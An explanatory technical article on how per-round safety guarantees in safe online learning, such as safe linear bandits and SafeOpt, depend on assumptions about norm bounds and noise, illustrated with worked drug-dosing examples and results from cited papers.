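# When the model is wrong: how per-round safety guarantees fail in online learning

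## What does a per-round safety guarantee promise, and on what conditions?

In online learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm called the learner picks an action in each round, gets some feedback on it, and uses the feedback to pick better actions later. This trial and error becomes a problem when some actions are dangerous and nobody knows beforehand exactly which ones. A drug dose can be toxic, a controller setting can make a robot unstable, and a change in electricity demand can overload a line. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have designed algorithms for such cases and proved that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learner plays no unsafe action in any round, including the early rounds when it knows very little. The user chooses the small number δ. This requirement is called per-round safety. The proof assumes a model of the unknown safety constraint, and the guarantee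 may not hold if that model is wrong.

### A toxicity limit with unknown weights

Suppose a clinic adjusts a combination of d drugs. In round t, the learner chooses a vector of doses x_t. The toxicity of the combination is θ∗ᵀx_t, a sum of the doses weighted by an unknown vector θ∗. The goal is to maximize medical benefit while keeping θ∗ᵀx_t ≤ b in every round, where b is a known limit. After each round, the learner receives a blood test reading z_t = θ∗ᵀx_t + η_t, where η_t is measurement noise. The limit applies to the true toxicity, not the reading. Because of the noise, a safe combination can give a reading above b, and an unsafe one can give a reading below it.

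*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) studies this formulation, with toxicity limits in clinical trials as one motivating example. When the benefit is also an unknown linear function of the action, the problem is a safe linear bandit ("bandit" means the learner gets feedback only on the action it played). Researchers measure the learner's performance by its regret, the total benefit it lost compared with the best safe action.

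Much of the work on unknown constraints guarantees less than this. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) reviews research on "long-term" constraints, which limit the sum of the violations over all T rounds. The first algorithm of this kind, from 2012, allowed a total that grows as T^(3/4). The average violation per round then shrinks to zero as T grows, but over 10,000 rounds the total can still be on the order of 1,000 units. Later algorithms achieve a total that does not grow with T. But in a plain sum, a round far below the limit offsets a round above it, so a patient who receives a toxic dose on Monday and nothing on Tuesday may show no violation in total.

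This accounting can be sensible for a budget or an average load, but it fails where a single violation does lasting harm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the examples of injury to a patient and a crash that destroys a robot. They also point out that some crashes only spoil an experimental run, and that a method that accepts a few of these may find better robot policies. Per-round safety is therefore not always the right requirement. It also makes the problem harder. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, remark that many of the difficulties disappear when constraint values only have to be small on average. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, offer another weaker guarantee, safety in expectation, alongside the high-probability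 kind. It requires the toxicity in each round to stay within the limit on average over the randomness of the run, so low doses in some runs can offset an overdose in others.

The high-probability, per-round requirement is

P( θ∗ᵀx_t ≤ b for all t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for all t" are inside the probability, so δ bounds the chance of any violation during the whole run. A separate 1% risk in each round would make at least one violation more than 99% likely over 500 independent rounds.

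### From noisy readings to certified doses

Nearly all the linear algorithms get their safety guarantees from one result. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) shows how to build a confidence set for an unknown weight vector, which is a set of candidate vectors that contains the true one in all rounds with probability at least 1−δ. The paper uses this set to maximize reward, while the safety literature applies it to the constraint.

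The learner starts with a ridge estimate, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty λ > 0 that pulls the estimate toward zero:

V_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ  and  θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ x_s z_s,

where both sums run over the past rounds s = 1, …, t−1. The matrix V_t records how much the learner has explored in each direction. From it comes a width for every possible action,

w_t(x) = √( xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x ),

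which is the norm of x weighted by V_t⁻¹. The width is small for combinations similar to those the learner has often tried and large for unfamiliar ones.

Next comes the size of the error. Substituting z_s = θ∗ᵀx_s + η_s into the estimate gives, for any action x,

xᵀθ̂_t − xᵀθ∗ = xᵀV_t⁻¹ Σ x_s η_s − λ xᵀV_t⁻¹θ∗.

The first term is the accumulated noise, and the second is the bias from the ridge penalty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most w_t(x) · √λ · ‖θ∗‖. Since ‖θ∗‖ is unknown, the user has to supply a norm bound S ≥ ‖θ∗‖.

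The noise term needs an assumption about tails. The noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R if, given everything that happened before round t,

E[ exp(u η_t) ] ≤ exp( u²R²/2 ) for every real number u.

Under this condition, the noise has mean zero, variance at most R², and tails that fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The condition holds for zero-mean normal noise with that standard deviation and for any zero-mean noise confined to an interval of length 2R.

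Textbook regression intervals do not apply here, because the learner picks each dose in the light of earlier readings, and the data points therefore depend on one another. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name several earlier papers that overlooked this and contained errors as a result. Their own proof goes as follows. Fix a direction u and multiply together, over all past rounds, the factors exp( η_s uᵀx_s/R − (uᵀx_s)²/2 ). The sub-Gaussian condition keeps the expected value of each factor, given the past, at or below 1, so the running product also has expectation at most 1, whatever rule the learner uses to choose its actions. Now average the product over directions u from a normal distribution with covariance (λI)⁻¹. The integral has a closed form,

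√( det(λI) / det(V_t) ) · exp( N_t² / 2R² ),

where N_t is the length of the noise vector Σ x_s η_s as measured by V_t⁻¹. A nonnegative quantity with expectation at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ (Markov's inequality), and solving for N_t gives an upper limit on the noise term. One more step extends the limit to all rounds at once: apply the argument at the first round in which the limit fails, if there is one.

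Adding the two parts gives the confidence radius

β_t = R √( 2 ln( det(V_t)^(1/2) det(λI)^(−1/2) / δ ) ) + √λ · S.

With probability at least 1−δ, the error |xᵀθ̂_t − xᵀθ∗| is at most β_t w_t(x) for every action x and every round t. This event is called coverage. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around θ̂_t, long in the directions the learner has hardly explored, and coverage means that θ∗ lies inside it in every round. Many of the safety papers replace the determinant formula for β_t with a simpler and somewhat larger expression, R √( d ln( (1 + (t−1)D²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ · S, which is valid if no action is longer than D. This condition is harmless because the learner chooses the actions.

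The learner may now play only those actions that respect the limit for every weight vector in the confidence set. Checking infinitely many vectors sounds impractical, but Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, spell out why a single inequality is enough. The largest value of xᵀv over all v in the ellipsoid is exactly θ̂_tᵀx + β_t w_t(x), so the certified safe set consists of the actions with

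θ̂_tᵀx + β_t w_t(x) ≤ b.

The proof of safety is then one line. If coverage holds and x_t belongs to the certified set, then

θ∗ᵀx_t ≤ θ̂_tᵀx_t + β_t w_t(x_t) ≤ b.

The first inequality follows from coverage and the second from membership in the set. Coverage holds in all rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ, so safety does too. The argument does not depend on how the learner chooses among the certified actions.

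Consider a single drug, with the dose on a scale from 0 to 1 and the limit at b = 1. Let the true weight be 1.6, so that the highest safe dose is 0.625. The user sets S = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Before any data arrive, the norm bound alone certifies doses up to b/S = 0.5. After 20 rounds at that dose, if the noise averages out, the estimate is 1.597 and the confidence interval reaches up to 1.842, which certifies doses up to 0.543. After 500 rounds at the same dose, the highest certified dose is 0.605. It approaches the true limit from below and never exceeds it if coverage holds.

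### One argument, several algorithms

The published algorithms differ mostly in how they choose an action from the certified set. Moradipari and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a random but plausible reward vector and plays the certified action that is best for it. The bandit algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues first finds the most promising direction in a larger, optimistic set of actions, then scales the action down along that direction until it is certified. The earlier *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) covers a setting where the learner observes its losses but not the constraint. The same unknown vector determines both, so a confidence set built from the losses can still be used to certify actions.

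Online convex optimization is a related problem in which the costs are convex functions that an adversary may change from round to round, while the unknown linear constraints stay fixed. Chaudhary and Kalathil handle it in two stages. The learner first plays small random perturbations of an action already known to be safe, estimates the constraints, and fixes a certified set. It then runs ordinary gradient descent, projecting each step back into that set. They allot each of the m constraints a failure probability of δ/m. The regret grows as T^(2/3), largely because of the separate exploration stage. The 2024 algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues explores and optimizes at the same time and reduces the growth to about √T under the same assumptions, but its safety proof is still the one given above.

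Sridharan and Yoo extend the argument beyond linear constraints. They assume only that the true constraint function belongs to some class F, and the linear functions are one possible choice of F. The learner keeps the functions in F that fit its readings well enough, and it plays an action only if the action is safe under all of them.

### The kernel version and SafeOpt

A linear constraint is often too crude for tuning a controller or a medical device, and for these tasks engineers tend to use safe Bayesian optimization. The unknown function f can have almost any smooth shape, and a Gaussian process serves as the estimator. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The user picks a kernel k(x, x′), which fixes how strongly the values at two inputs correlate. After some noisy readings y of the function,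 the estimate at x and its standard deviation are

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y  and  σ_t(x) = √( k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x) ),

where K_t holds the kernel values between all past inputs, k_t(x) holds those between the past inputs and x, and λ is the nominal noise variance.

Papers in this literature reverse the inequality and write safety as f(x) ≥ h, where h is a threshold and f might be patient comfort or controller performance. The dose limit fits this form with f(x) = −θ∗ᵀx and h = −b.

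Fiedler and colleagues explain why treating μ_t ± 2σ_t as a 95% interval does not give the required guarantee. The standard deviation describes uncertainty at one input, but the learner needs bounds that hold at all inputs and in all rounds simultaneously. The Gaussian process also treats f as random, whereas in the safety problem f is one fixed function and the only randomness is in the data.

What takes the place of "θ∗ has norm at most S" is a condition on f. Every kernel generates a class of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, Σ α_i k(·, x_i), together with their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs i and j. A function that wiggles more than the kernel would lead one to expect has a large norm. If f belongs to this class, its norm is at most B, and the noise is sub-Gaussian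 with constant R, then f(x) lies within β_t σ_t(x) of μ_t(x) everywhere and always, with probability at least 1−δ, for

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Fiedler and colleagues trace this form to Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. The linear formula is a special case of it. With the kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′, the RKHS norm of f is ‖θ∗‖, the standard deviation σ_t(x) equals √λ · w_t(x), and β_t σ_t(x) is the same margin as in the linear formula.

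SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the standard algorithm built on such bounds. It starts from a set Z_0 of inputs that the user knows to be safe. In each round it computes a lower bound ℓ_t(x), in essence μ(x) − βσ(x) from the data so far and never lower than an earlier bound, and enlarges the set:

Z_t = all inputs x′ for which some x in Z_{t−1} has ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

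Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs and L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. If f is safely above the threshold h at x, it cannot fall below h at inputs close to x, and L determines how close they must be. The algorithm evaluates the most uncertain input in Z_t among those that might be the best or might help to enlarge the set. Some popular variants, mainly in robotics, don't use L and accept an input when its own lower bound is at least h.

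### The conditions and where they enter

Four conditions support the theorem in both versions. SafeOpt in its original form adds a correct L as a fifth.

| Condition | Linear version | Kernel version | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function class | The constraint is exactly θ∗ᵀx, with the same θ∗ in all rounds | f belongs to the RKHS of the chosen kernel | The first step of the proof; no term in β_t |
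| Noise | Mean zero given the past, sub-Gaussian with constant R | The same | The factor R in β_t |
| Norm bound | ‖θ∗‖ ≤ S | RKHS norm of f ≤ B | The term √λ · S, or B, in β_t |
| Safe start | A known safe action | A known safe set Z_0 | The first rounds, before the readings are of use |

Each of these conditions can be false. The first differs from the others because no number represents it. The derivation of the error formula for θ̂_t starts by replacing each reading with θ∗ᵀx_s plus noise. If no vector θ∗ makes that replacement correct, neither R nor S accounts for the difference.

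Several algorithms use the norm bound S twice, and one use is to determine what counts as safe before the learner has any readings. Amani and colleagues begin with the actions that are safe for every vector of norm at most S, just as the dose example began at b/S. The bandit algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues allows any action of length up to b/S in every round, regardless of the readings. Chaudhary and Kalathil use their norm bound to decide how far the learner may stray from the baseline action while it explores.

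Every method needs a safe start, because a learner with no data has no other grounds for preferring one action to another. The strength of this assumption varies between papers. Chaudhary and Kalathil require a baseline action that is strictly inside the limit and whose exact constraint value is known. They argue that this is realistic because a system in operation usually has a conservative default setting and plenty of data about it. Hutchinson and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, assume that the zero action is available and that b is positive, which for a drug means that a dose of zero is safe. Sridharan and Yoo require initial actions that are safe under every function in F.

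### What δ covers

The theorem guarantees that P(all rounds safe) ≥ 1−δ if the function class, the noise constant, the norm bound and the safe start are all correct. The probability is over the noise and any random choices the learner makes, with the constraint held fixed. If the same trial were run many times with δ = 0.05, the same θ∗ and fresh measurement errors each time, at most about one run in twenty would contain an unsafe dose.

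Lowering δ has only a small effect on the certified dose, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In the dose example, reducing δ by a factor of 500, from 0.05 to 0.0001, lowers the certified dose after 20 rounds from 0.543 to 0.524. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use 0.0001 in their own experiments. But δ limits the probability of a violation only if all the theorem's conditions hold. If the user gives a probability q to at least one condition being false, the theorem limits the overall probability of a violation only to about δ + q. With q = 0.1, the limit is roughly 15% for δ = 0.05 and 10% for δ = 0.0001, and no smaller δ brings it below 10%. The actual probability may be lower, because a false condition need not lead to an unsafe action, depending on which condition is false and by how much.

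## What happens when the assumed bound on the parameter norm is wrong?

If the norm bound (S for a linear constraint, B for a function in an RKHS) is too small, the confidence set may exclude the true constraint, so the learner may certify unsafe actions as safe. If the bound is too large, the safety theorem still holds, but the learner may be unable to explore.

### A potent drug and a bound that is too small

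In this version of the single-drug example, the drug is more potent. The true weight is θ∗ = 8 and the limit is b = 1, so the highest safe dose is 0.125. The learner has ten readings at a dose of 0.1, which the clinic already knew to be safe, and the noise averages to zero. The settings are λ = 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

The average reading is 0.8, which points to a weight of 8. But the ridge estimate is only 0.8/1.1 ≈ 0.73, eleven times too small, because the penalty λ = 1 outweighs the ten small doses, which add just 0.1 to V. The term √λ · S in the confidence radius is there to make up for this shrinkage. The noise part of the radius comes to 0.305, so β = 0.305 + S, and the certified dose depends almost entirely on what the user entered for S:

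| Assumed S | Upper end of the interval for θ∗ | Highest certified dose | True toxicity at that dose (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 77.3 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 8.65 | 0.116 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 4.83 | 0.207 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.507 | 4.06 |

With S = 1, the learner certifies a dose at four times the toxicity limit as safe. The first reading at that dose would be far above any value the model predicts, but the patient would already have received the overdose.

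More data would eventually correct the error, since the shrinkage fades as V grows. But if the learner stayed at a dose of 0.1, the interval for S = 1 would not include the true weight until after about 3,400 readings. A low S therefore does most of its damage in the early rounds, where per-round safety is also required.

A smaller λ reduces the dependence on S. With λ = 0.01 and S = 1, the same ten readings certify doses up to 0.116, which is safe, but the margin is smaller than the theorem requires. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, the certified limit after these ten readings has about a 1.8% chance of exceeding 0.125, while δ allows only 1% for the whole run. A small λ also helps only in directions the learner has explored. In a direction without data, the width w is 1/√λ, so the product √λ · S · w equals S and the learner relies entirely on the user's value of S. Algorithms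 that also allow any action of length b/S regardless of the readings are at greater risk. With S = 1, they would permit a dose of 1 in the first round, with a toxicity of 8.

### SafeOpt with the wrong norm

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect in safe Bayesian optimization. They generated a function with RKHS norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2, using the squared exponential kernel (a standard choice whose functions are very smooth), and set the safety threshold a little below the function's average value. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a slope limit L about 10% above the steepest true slope, then ran it 10,000 times with δ = 0.01, each time from a random safe starting point and with fresh normal noise. At this δ, the theorem would allow about 100 unsafe runs.

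When the assumed bound B equaled the true norm, no run contained an unsafe evaluation. When B was 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs did. When β_t was fixed at 2 in every round, 2,862 runs did.

The last setting is a shortcut that many practitioners use. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical β_t with a heuristic, and they list published examples with constants of 2, 3 and 4. The older formulas for β_t often gave values so large that they prevented exploration, and they contained a quantity that is hard to compute. But β_t includes B as a summand, so a function of norm 10 needs a β_t above 10. Even for B = 0, the formula gives at least 3.03 if δ = 0.01 and λ = R². A user could look for a working constant by trial and error, but the trials might be unsafe.

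How much can one test function show? The theorem makes a claim about every function whose norm is at most B, so a single function is enough to prove that the claim fails once B is wrong. It cannot show how often violations would occur on other functions. The paper's summary of runs on 100 random functions of norm 10 helps here:

| Setting | Unsafe runs, average function | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
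|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The two worst-case figures equal the rates for the single function, so 2,862 and 1,338 describe an unfavorable case, not a typical one. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and a user has only one function, which may be the bad one. Someone who tested B = 2.5 on a random selection of such functions could easily miss this and conclude that the setting was good enough, because its average is below the 1% that δ permits. All of these functions are also synthetic and come from exactly the kernel that the algorithm uses, while in an application the kernel may be wrong as well.

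In a separate test of coverage alone, Fiedler and colleagues again took 100 functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 data sets for each, with 100 inputs between 0 and 1. For every data set they checked whether the whole function, from −2 to 2, stayed inside the band μ ± 2σ. On average it left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. If this is the standard deviation across functions, it is close to the maximum possible for that average, about 4,450, which occurs only if every function fails either always or never. In that case, the band is probably right nearly always for most of the functions and wrong nearly always for a minority.

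The formulas suggest why. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the band there is ±β. Setting β = 2 therefore assumes that the function stays between −2 and 2 in such regions, but a function of norm 10 can reach 10. Some functions stay within ±2 and others don't, and fresh noise makes little difference to whether the band contains them. Even when the band fails, the learner may not act unsafely, because the failure may be in a region it never approaches, or on the upper side, where an error does not affect safety. This is presumably one reason why SafeOpt with β = 2 was unsafe in about 4% of runs on average although the band failed in about 27% of the data sets. However, the two experiments collected their data differently.

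### Why a very large bound is no cure

As a precaution, one can choose a B that is certainly big enough, but this can keep runs from ever starting to explore. In the table above, 30% of the runs never started exploring when B was the true norm, and 68% never did when B was twice the true norm.

A rough calculation explains this. Suppose there is no noise, the function has the value 1 at the starting input, and the threshold is 0. The kernel is squared exponential with length scale ℓ, the distance over which function values remain strongly correlated. In the variants of SafeOpt that don't use a Lipschitz constant, the learner can then certify inputs up to a distance of about ℓ/B, which is 0.2ℓ for B = 5 and 0.04ℓ for B = 25. SafeOpt chooses from a grid of candidate inputs, and if the grid spacing is wider than the certified distance, it can't certify any new input. Repeating the measurement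 at the starting input doesn't help, because the uncertainty about its neighbors is not due to noise. A linear learner in one dimension can still learn from small doses, but slowly. With S = 80 and λ = 1, the potent drug starts at a dose of 0.0125, and raising V from 1 to 2 takes 6,400 readings at that dose.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both errors on one synthetic function with a true norm of 5. SafeOpt evaluated unsafe inputs when the guessed norm was 1. When the guess was 25, it stayed safe but did not find the optimum in the available iterations. In another example, a guess of five times the true norm left the algorithm unable to certify any input as safe. The pattern was similar in simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft. The low guess led to frequent safety violations, including crashes of the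 lander, while the high guess mostly led to overly cautious exploration or an early stop.

Even a correct bound can be larger than the task requires. Tokmak and colleagues point out that functions in control problems are often roughest in the unsafe region. Their example is a system whose state is multiplied by a factor a at every step. The state decays at a = 0.9999 and grows exponentially at a = 1.0001, so performance changes abruptly between the two. The norm of the whole function includes that change, so a learner that uses it has to be as cautious in the smooth region where it operates as it would be in the rough one.

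### Why engineers cannot supply B

Because an error of a factor of four causes violations and a factor of two stops most runs, the user would need to know B fairly accurately. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound, except in trivial cases. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat this finding for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, and conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently be made reliably safe in practice as long as their safety depends on B.

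The bound B is hard to choose because a very small ripple can contribute more to the norm than the main curve. For many common kernels, the squared norm is a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with higher weights for higher frequencies. For the squared exponential kernel, the weight grows as exp(ω²ℓ²/2), where ω is the frequency and ℓ is the length scale. A ripple with ωℓ = 6, roughly one full wave per length scale, therefore contributes about exp(9) ≈ 8,100 times as much to the norm as a slow variation of the same height. If the ripple were one-thousandth as high as the main curve, it would still contribute about eight times as much as the curve itself. An engineer may know the range of a performance curve and have a fair idea of its steepest slope, but is unlikely to know whether it contains a ripple that small. B also depends on the kernel and the length scale, so experience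 with it in one project may be of no use in the next.

Other kernel methods have not had to solve this problem. For example, Fiedler and colleagues note that the theory of support vector machines assumes that the target function belongs to a suitable space, but the algorithm doesn't need the function's norm as an input. They base safety on a limit on the function's slope instead.

### Estimating the norm from data

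The learner's own readings can show that a guess at the norm is too low, but never that it is high enough. Among all functions in the RKHS that pass through a given set of noiseless points, one has the smallest norm, and the true function's norm must be at least as large. But the true function may contain an additional component that is zero at every measured input, and that component can have any norm. An upper limit on the norm therefore always requires a further assumption about how the function behaves between the readings.

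Tokmak and colleagues build an algorithm on such an assumption. In every iteration, it simulates m = 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far, up to noise. Each one is a sum of about 500 kernel functions. Some of these are centered at the measured inputs, with coefficients that make the sum fit the readings. The others have random centers and random coefficients between −1 and 1. Because the algorithm constructs the 1,000 functions itself, it can compute their norms exactly.

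It then sorts the 1,000 norms, discards the r largest as outliers, and uses the largest remaining one as B_t. The number r comes from the scenario approach, a technique from optimization that replaces an unknown requirement with many random samples of it. The algorithm takes the largest r for which

Σ_{i=0}^{r} C(m, i) γ^i (1−γ)^(m−i) ≤ κ,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of m. With γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the values in the paper, r is about 78, so B_t lies near the 92nd percentile of the simulated norms. A neural network provides a second estimate, which can raise the result but plays no part in the proof. If the new value is higher than the one from the previous iteration, the algorithm keeps the old one.

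With confidence at least 1−κ over the draw of the simulated functions, B_t is at least as large as the true norm with probability at least 1−γ. Together with the noise, this gives a probability of at least (1−γ)(1−δ) that all evaluations are safe, which is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 for the values in the paper. The guarantee therefore allows about an 11% chance of a violation, compared with 1% for a user who knows B. A smaller γ would reduce this chance, but with γ = 0.01 the rule discards only two of the 1,000 norms, and B_t moves close to the largest.

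An earlier algorithm, which Tokmak, Schön and Baumann published in 2024, used a cruder inequality and gave much looser estimates. Its guarantee covered only the norm estimate, not the safety of the evaluations.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the new method on 200 generated functions with norms between 1 and 10. It underestimated the norm for two of them, while γ = 0.1 would have allowed about 20. On the one-dimensional function with norm 5, the algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. It also tuned a controller for a real inverted pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. These last two runs used a version that estimates separate norms for small regions around the measured inputs, so that rough behavior elsewhere does not inflate the bound.

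These encouraging results depend on the assumption that replaces the guess of B, which is that, given the readings so far, the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the simulated norms. But the true function is fixed, and nobody knows what distribution it came from, if any. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their setting as essentially Bayesian. The 200 test functions were also sums of kernel functions with random centers, much like the simulated ones, so the test provides little evidence about functions generated in other ways.

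The method also still depends on the user's guess. With 500 random coefficients between −1 and 1 and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the expected squared norm is 500/3 before adding the part fitted to the data, which gives a norm of about 13. If the user allowed coefficients up to 2 in size, the norm would double. The readings correct the choice as they accumulate, but in the first iterations it largely determines B_t. Tokmak and colleagues sensibly recommend making the number and size of the coefficients large enough to cover a broad range of functions, but this advice doesn't specify how large that is.

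The step from one iteration to all of them also looks weaker than the rest of the proof. B_t never increases, so a single estimate that is too low makes all later ones too low. The proof limits the chance of an error to γ at any fixed iteration, then applies this limit to the iteration of the first error, which is random. The chances of error at different iterations could add up, and adding 30 chances of 10% each gives no guarantee. The two failures in 200 suggest that this did not happen in the test, but the stated 1−γ guarantee for the entire run may need a stronger argument.

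### Do norm-agnostic bandits solve the linear case?

A linear constraint has only d unknown weights, so once the learner has readings in all d directions, no component of the weight vector remains unmeasured. This makes it possible to do without S, and *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (Gales, Sethuraman and Jun, 2022) presents two algorithms that do. They aim to maximize an unknown linear reward with low regret and no safety constraint, so whether their confidence sets could certify safe actions is a separate question.

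The first algorithm, NAOFUL, replaces the term √λ · S in the confidence radius with R√d, which requires no bound on ‖θ∗‖. It also shrinks the penalty over time as λ_t = R²d/t^α, where a larger α shrinks it faster. The replacement is large enough once √λ_t · ‖θ∗‖ ≤ R√d, which holds from round t_0 = ‖θ∗‖^(2/α) onward. For ‖θ∗‖ = 8, t_0 is 64 with α = 1 and 8 with α = 2. Before t_0, the confidence set may exclude the true parameter.

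This is acceptable for regret, because each early round adds at most 2‖θ∗‖ and the total is a fixed amount that matters less as T grows. But a single unsafe action, even in round 3, breaks a per-round safety guarantee. The learner can't just wait until t_0 either, because t_0 depends on the unknown norm.

Suppose a learner dosing the potent drug used NAOFUL's confidence set as its safety certificate in the first round, with R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 split across the rounds. Then λ_1 = 0.01, the radius is 0.419, and the interval for the weight runs from −4.19 to 4.19. The learner would certify doses up to 0.238, where the true toxicity is 1.9. The set is "norm-agnostic" only in the sense that the user does not enter a bound, since in round one it implicitly bounds the weight's magnitude by 4.19.

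No other formula can avoid this, because with neither readings nor a norm bound, every nonzero dose is unsafe for some possible weight, and the only dose known to be safe is the starting one.

The second algorithm, OLSOFUL, drops the ridge penalty and starts with a warm-up phase that collects readings in every direction. Without the penalty there is no shrinkage, so the radius does not depend on S. But the warm-up selects the most extreme available actions in each direction because they are the most informative, and in a clinic these would be the highest doses.

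Suder and Laber (2025), in *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits*, show how a wrong norm bound affects regret. With a true norm of 5.77, standard algorithms with a bound of 1 failed to find the best action and kept losing reward at a constant rate, while a bound of 100 led to heavy losses early on but eventually worked. Their own method starts from a deliberately high bound and lowers it as data come in, setting each new bound to the length of the current estimate plus the largest error that the confidence set allows. In the potent-drug example with λ = 0.01, a first bound of 80 would fall to about 32 after the ten readings. This method suits safety better than NAOFUL does because it gives coverage from the first round, provided the first bound is valid. However, the bound falls only if the learner explores all directions, which a safety constraint may prevent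 for a long time.

OLSOFUL's use of least squares without a penalty can carry over, provided that the warm-up consists entirely of known safe actions. For the potent drug, the ten readings at a dose of 0.1 give an estimate of 8 with a margin of 0.96 at δ = 0.01. The learner could then certify doses up to 0.112 without any value for S, almost as much as with S = 8. With d drugs, the known safe combinations would have to cover all d directions, so a known safe dose of zero is not enough. If the clinic knows that every action of length up to r is safe, in every direction, then ‖θ∗‖ can be at most b/r, which is already a valid norm bound. A clinic or a plant operator may well find it easier to name a safe range r than to guess S directly.

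## What happens when the noise is heavier-tailed than assumed?

The user has to supply the noise constant R as well as the norm bound. If some measurement errors are much larger than R allows, a single error can move the estimate further than the radius accounts for, and the learner may certify unsafe actions as safe.

### One stray reading

In the single-drug example, the true weight is 1.6 and the limit is b = 1, so the highest safe dose is 0.625. The learner has 100 readings at a dose of 0.5, with λ = 1, S = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. If the noise averages out, V is 26, the estimate is 40/26 ≈ 1.538 and the radius is 2.353. The upper end of the confidence interval is then 2.000, so the learner certifies doses up to 0.5.

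Now suppose one of the 100 readings has an error of −50, perhaps from a faulty analyzer. The estimate falls by 0.5 × 50/26 ≈ 0.96, to 0.577. The margin stays at 0.461, because it depends only on the doses and the user's constants. The interval's upper end is then 1.038, so the learner certifies doses up to 0.963, where the true toxicity is 1.54. An error of +50 would only make the learner too cautious, with a certified limit of 0.338.

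Suppose that errors of −50 and +50 each occur with probability 1/2000 per round. The probability of at least one −50 error within 100 rounds is 1 − (1 − 1/2000)^100 ≈ 4.9%, while the theorem allows a 1% chance of a violation in the entire run. If the learner stays at a dose of 0.5, one −50 error is enough to make the interval exclude the true weight until the learner has about 500 readings, and the chance of such an error by then is about 22%.

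A laboratory would presumably discard a toxicity reading of −49, but an error of −21 would also put the true weight outside the interval after 100 readings. With λ = 0.01, which gives a tighter interval, an error of about −6 would be enough. Discarding implausible readings also changes the estimator, and the radius has to account for that change.

### The step that needs an exponential moment

The safety proof uses the sub-Gaussian condition in one step, to keep the expected value of each round's factor at or below 1. For a single drug, this factor is exp( aη_s − a²R²/2 ), where a is proportional to the dose. The running product of the factors is then a nonnegative supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. By Ville's inequality, if such a process starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas,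 2025, *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*).

Large errors dominate the exponential moment E[exp(aη)]. For a = 5, a stray error of +50 multiplies the product by about exp(250). Such an error occurs only once in 2,000 rounds, but it raises the expected factor from at most 1 to about 10^105. The product is then no longer a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

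### Wrong scale, wrong tails and dependent noise

Strictly speaking, the stray readings are a case of R being too small, because noise that never exceeds 50 in size is always sub-Gaussian for some R. With these strays, the smallest valid R is about 12.8, although the standard deviation of the noise is only 1.6. Setting R to 12.8 would make the guarantee valid, but the learner would then need about 84,000 readings at a dose of 0.5 before it could certify any higher dose.

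Smaller errors in R can be harmless, because the term √λ · S often leaves some slack. With λ = 1 and normal noise, the probability that the interval after 100 readings ends below the true weight reaches 2% only when the standard deviation is about ten times the assumed R. With λ = 0.01, a factor of three has the same effect. Papers on safe bandits usually take R as given. For example, *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) assumes sub-Gaussian noise with constant 1.

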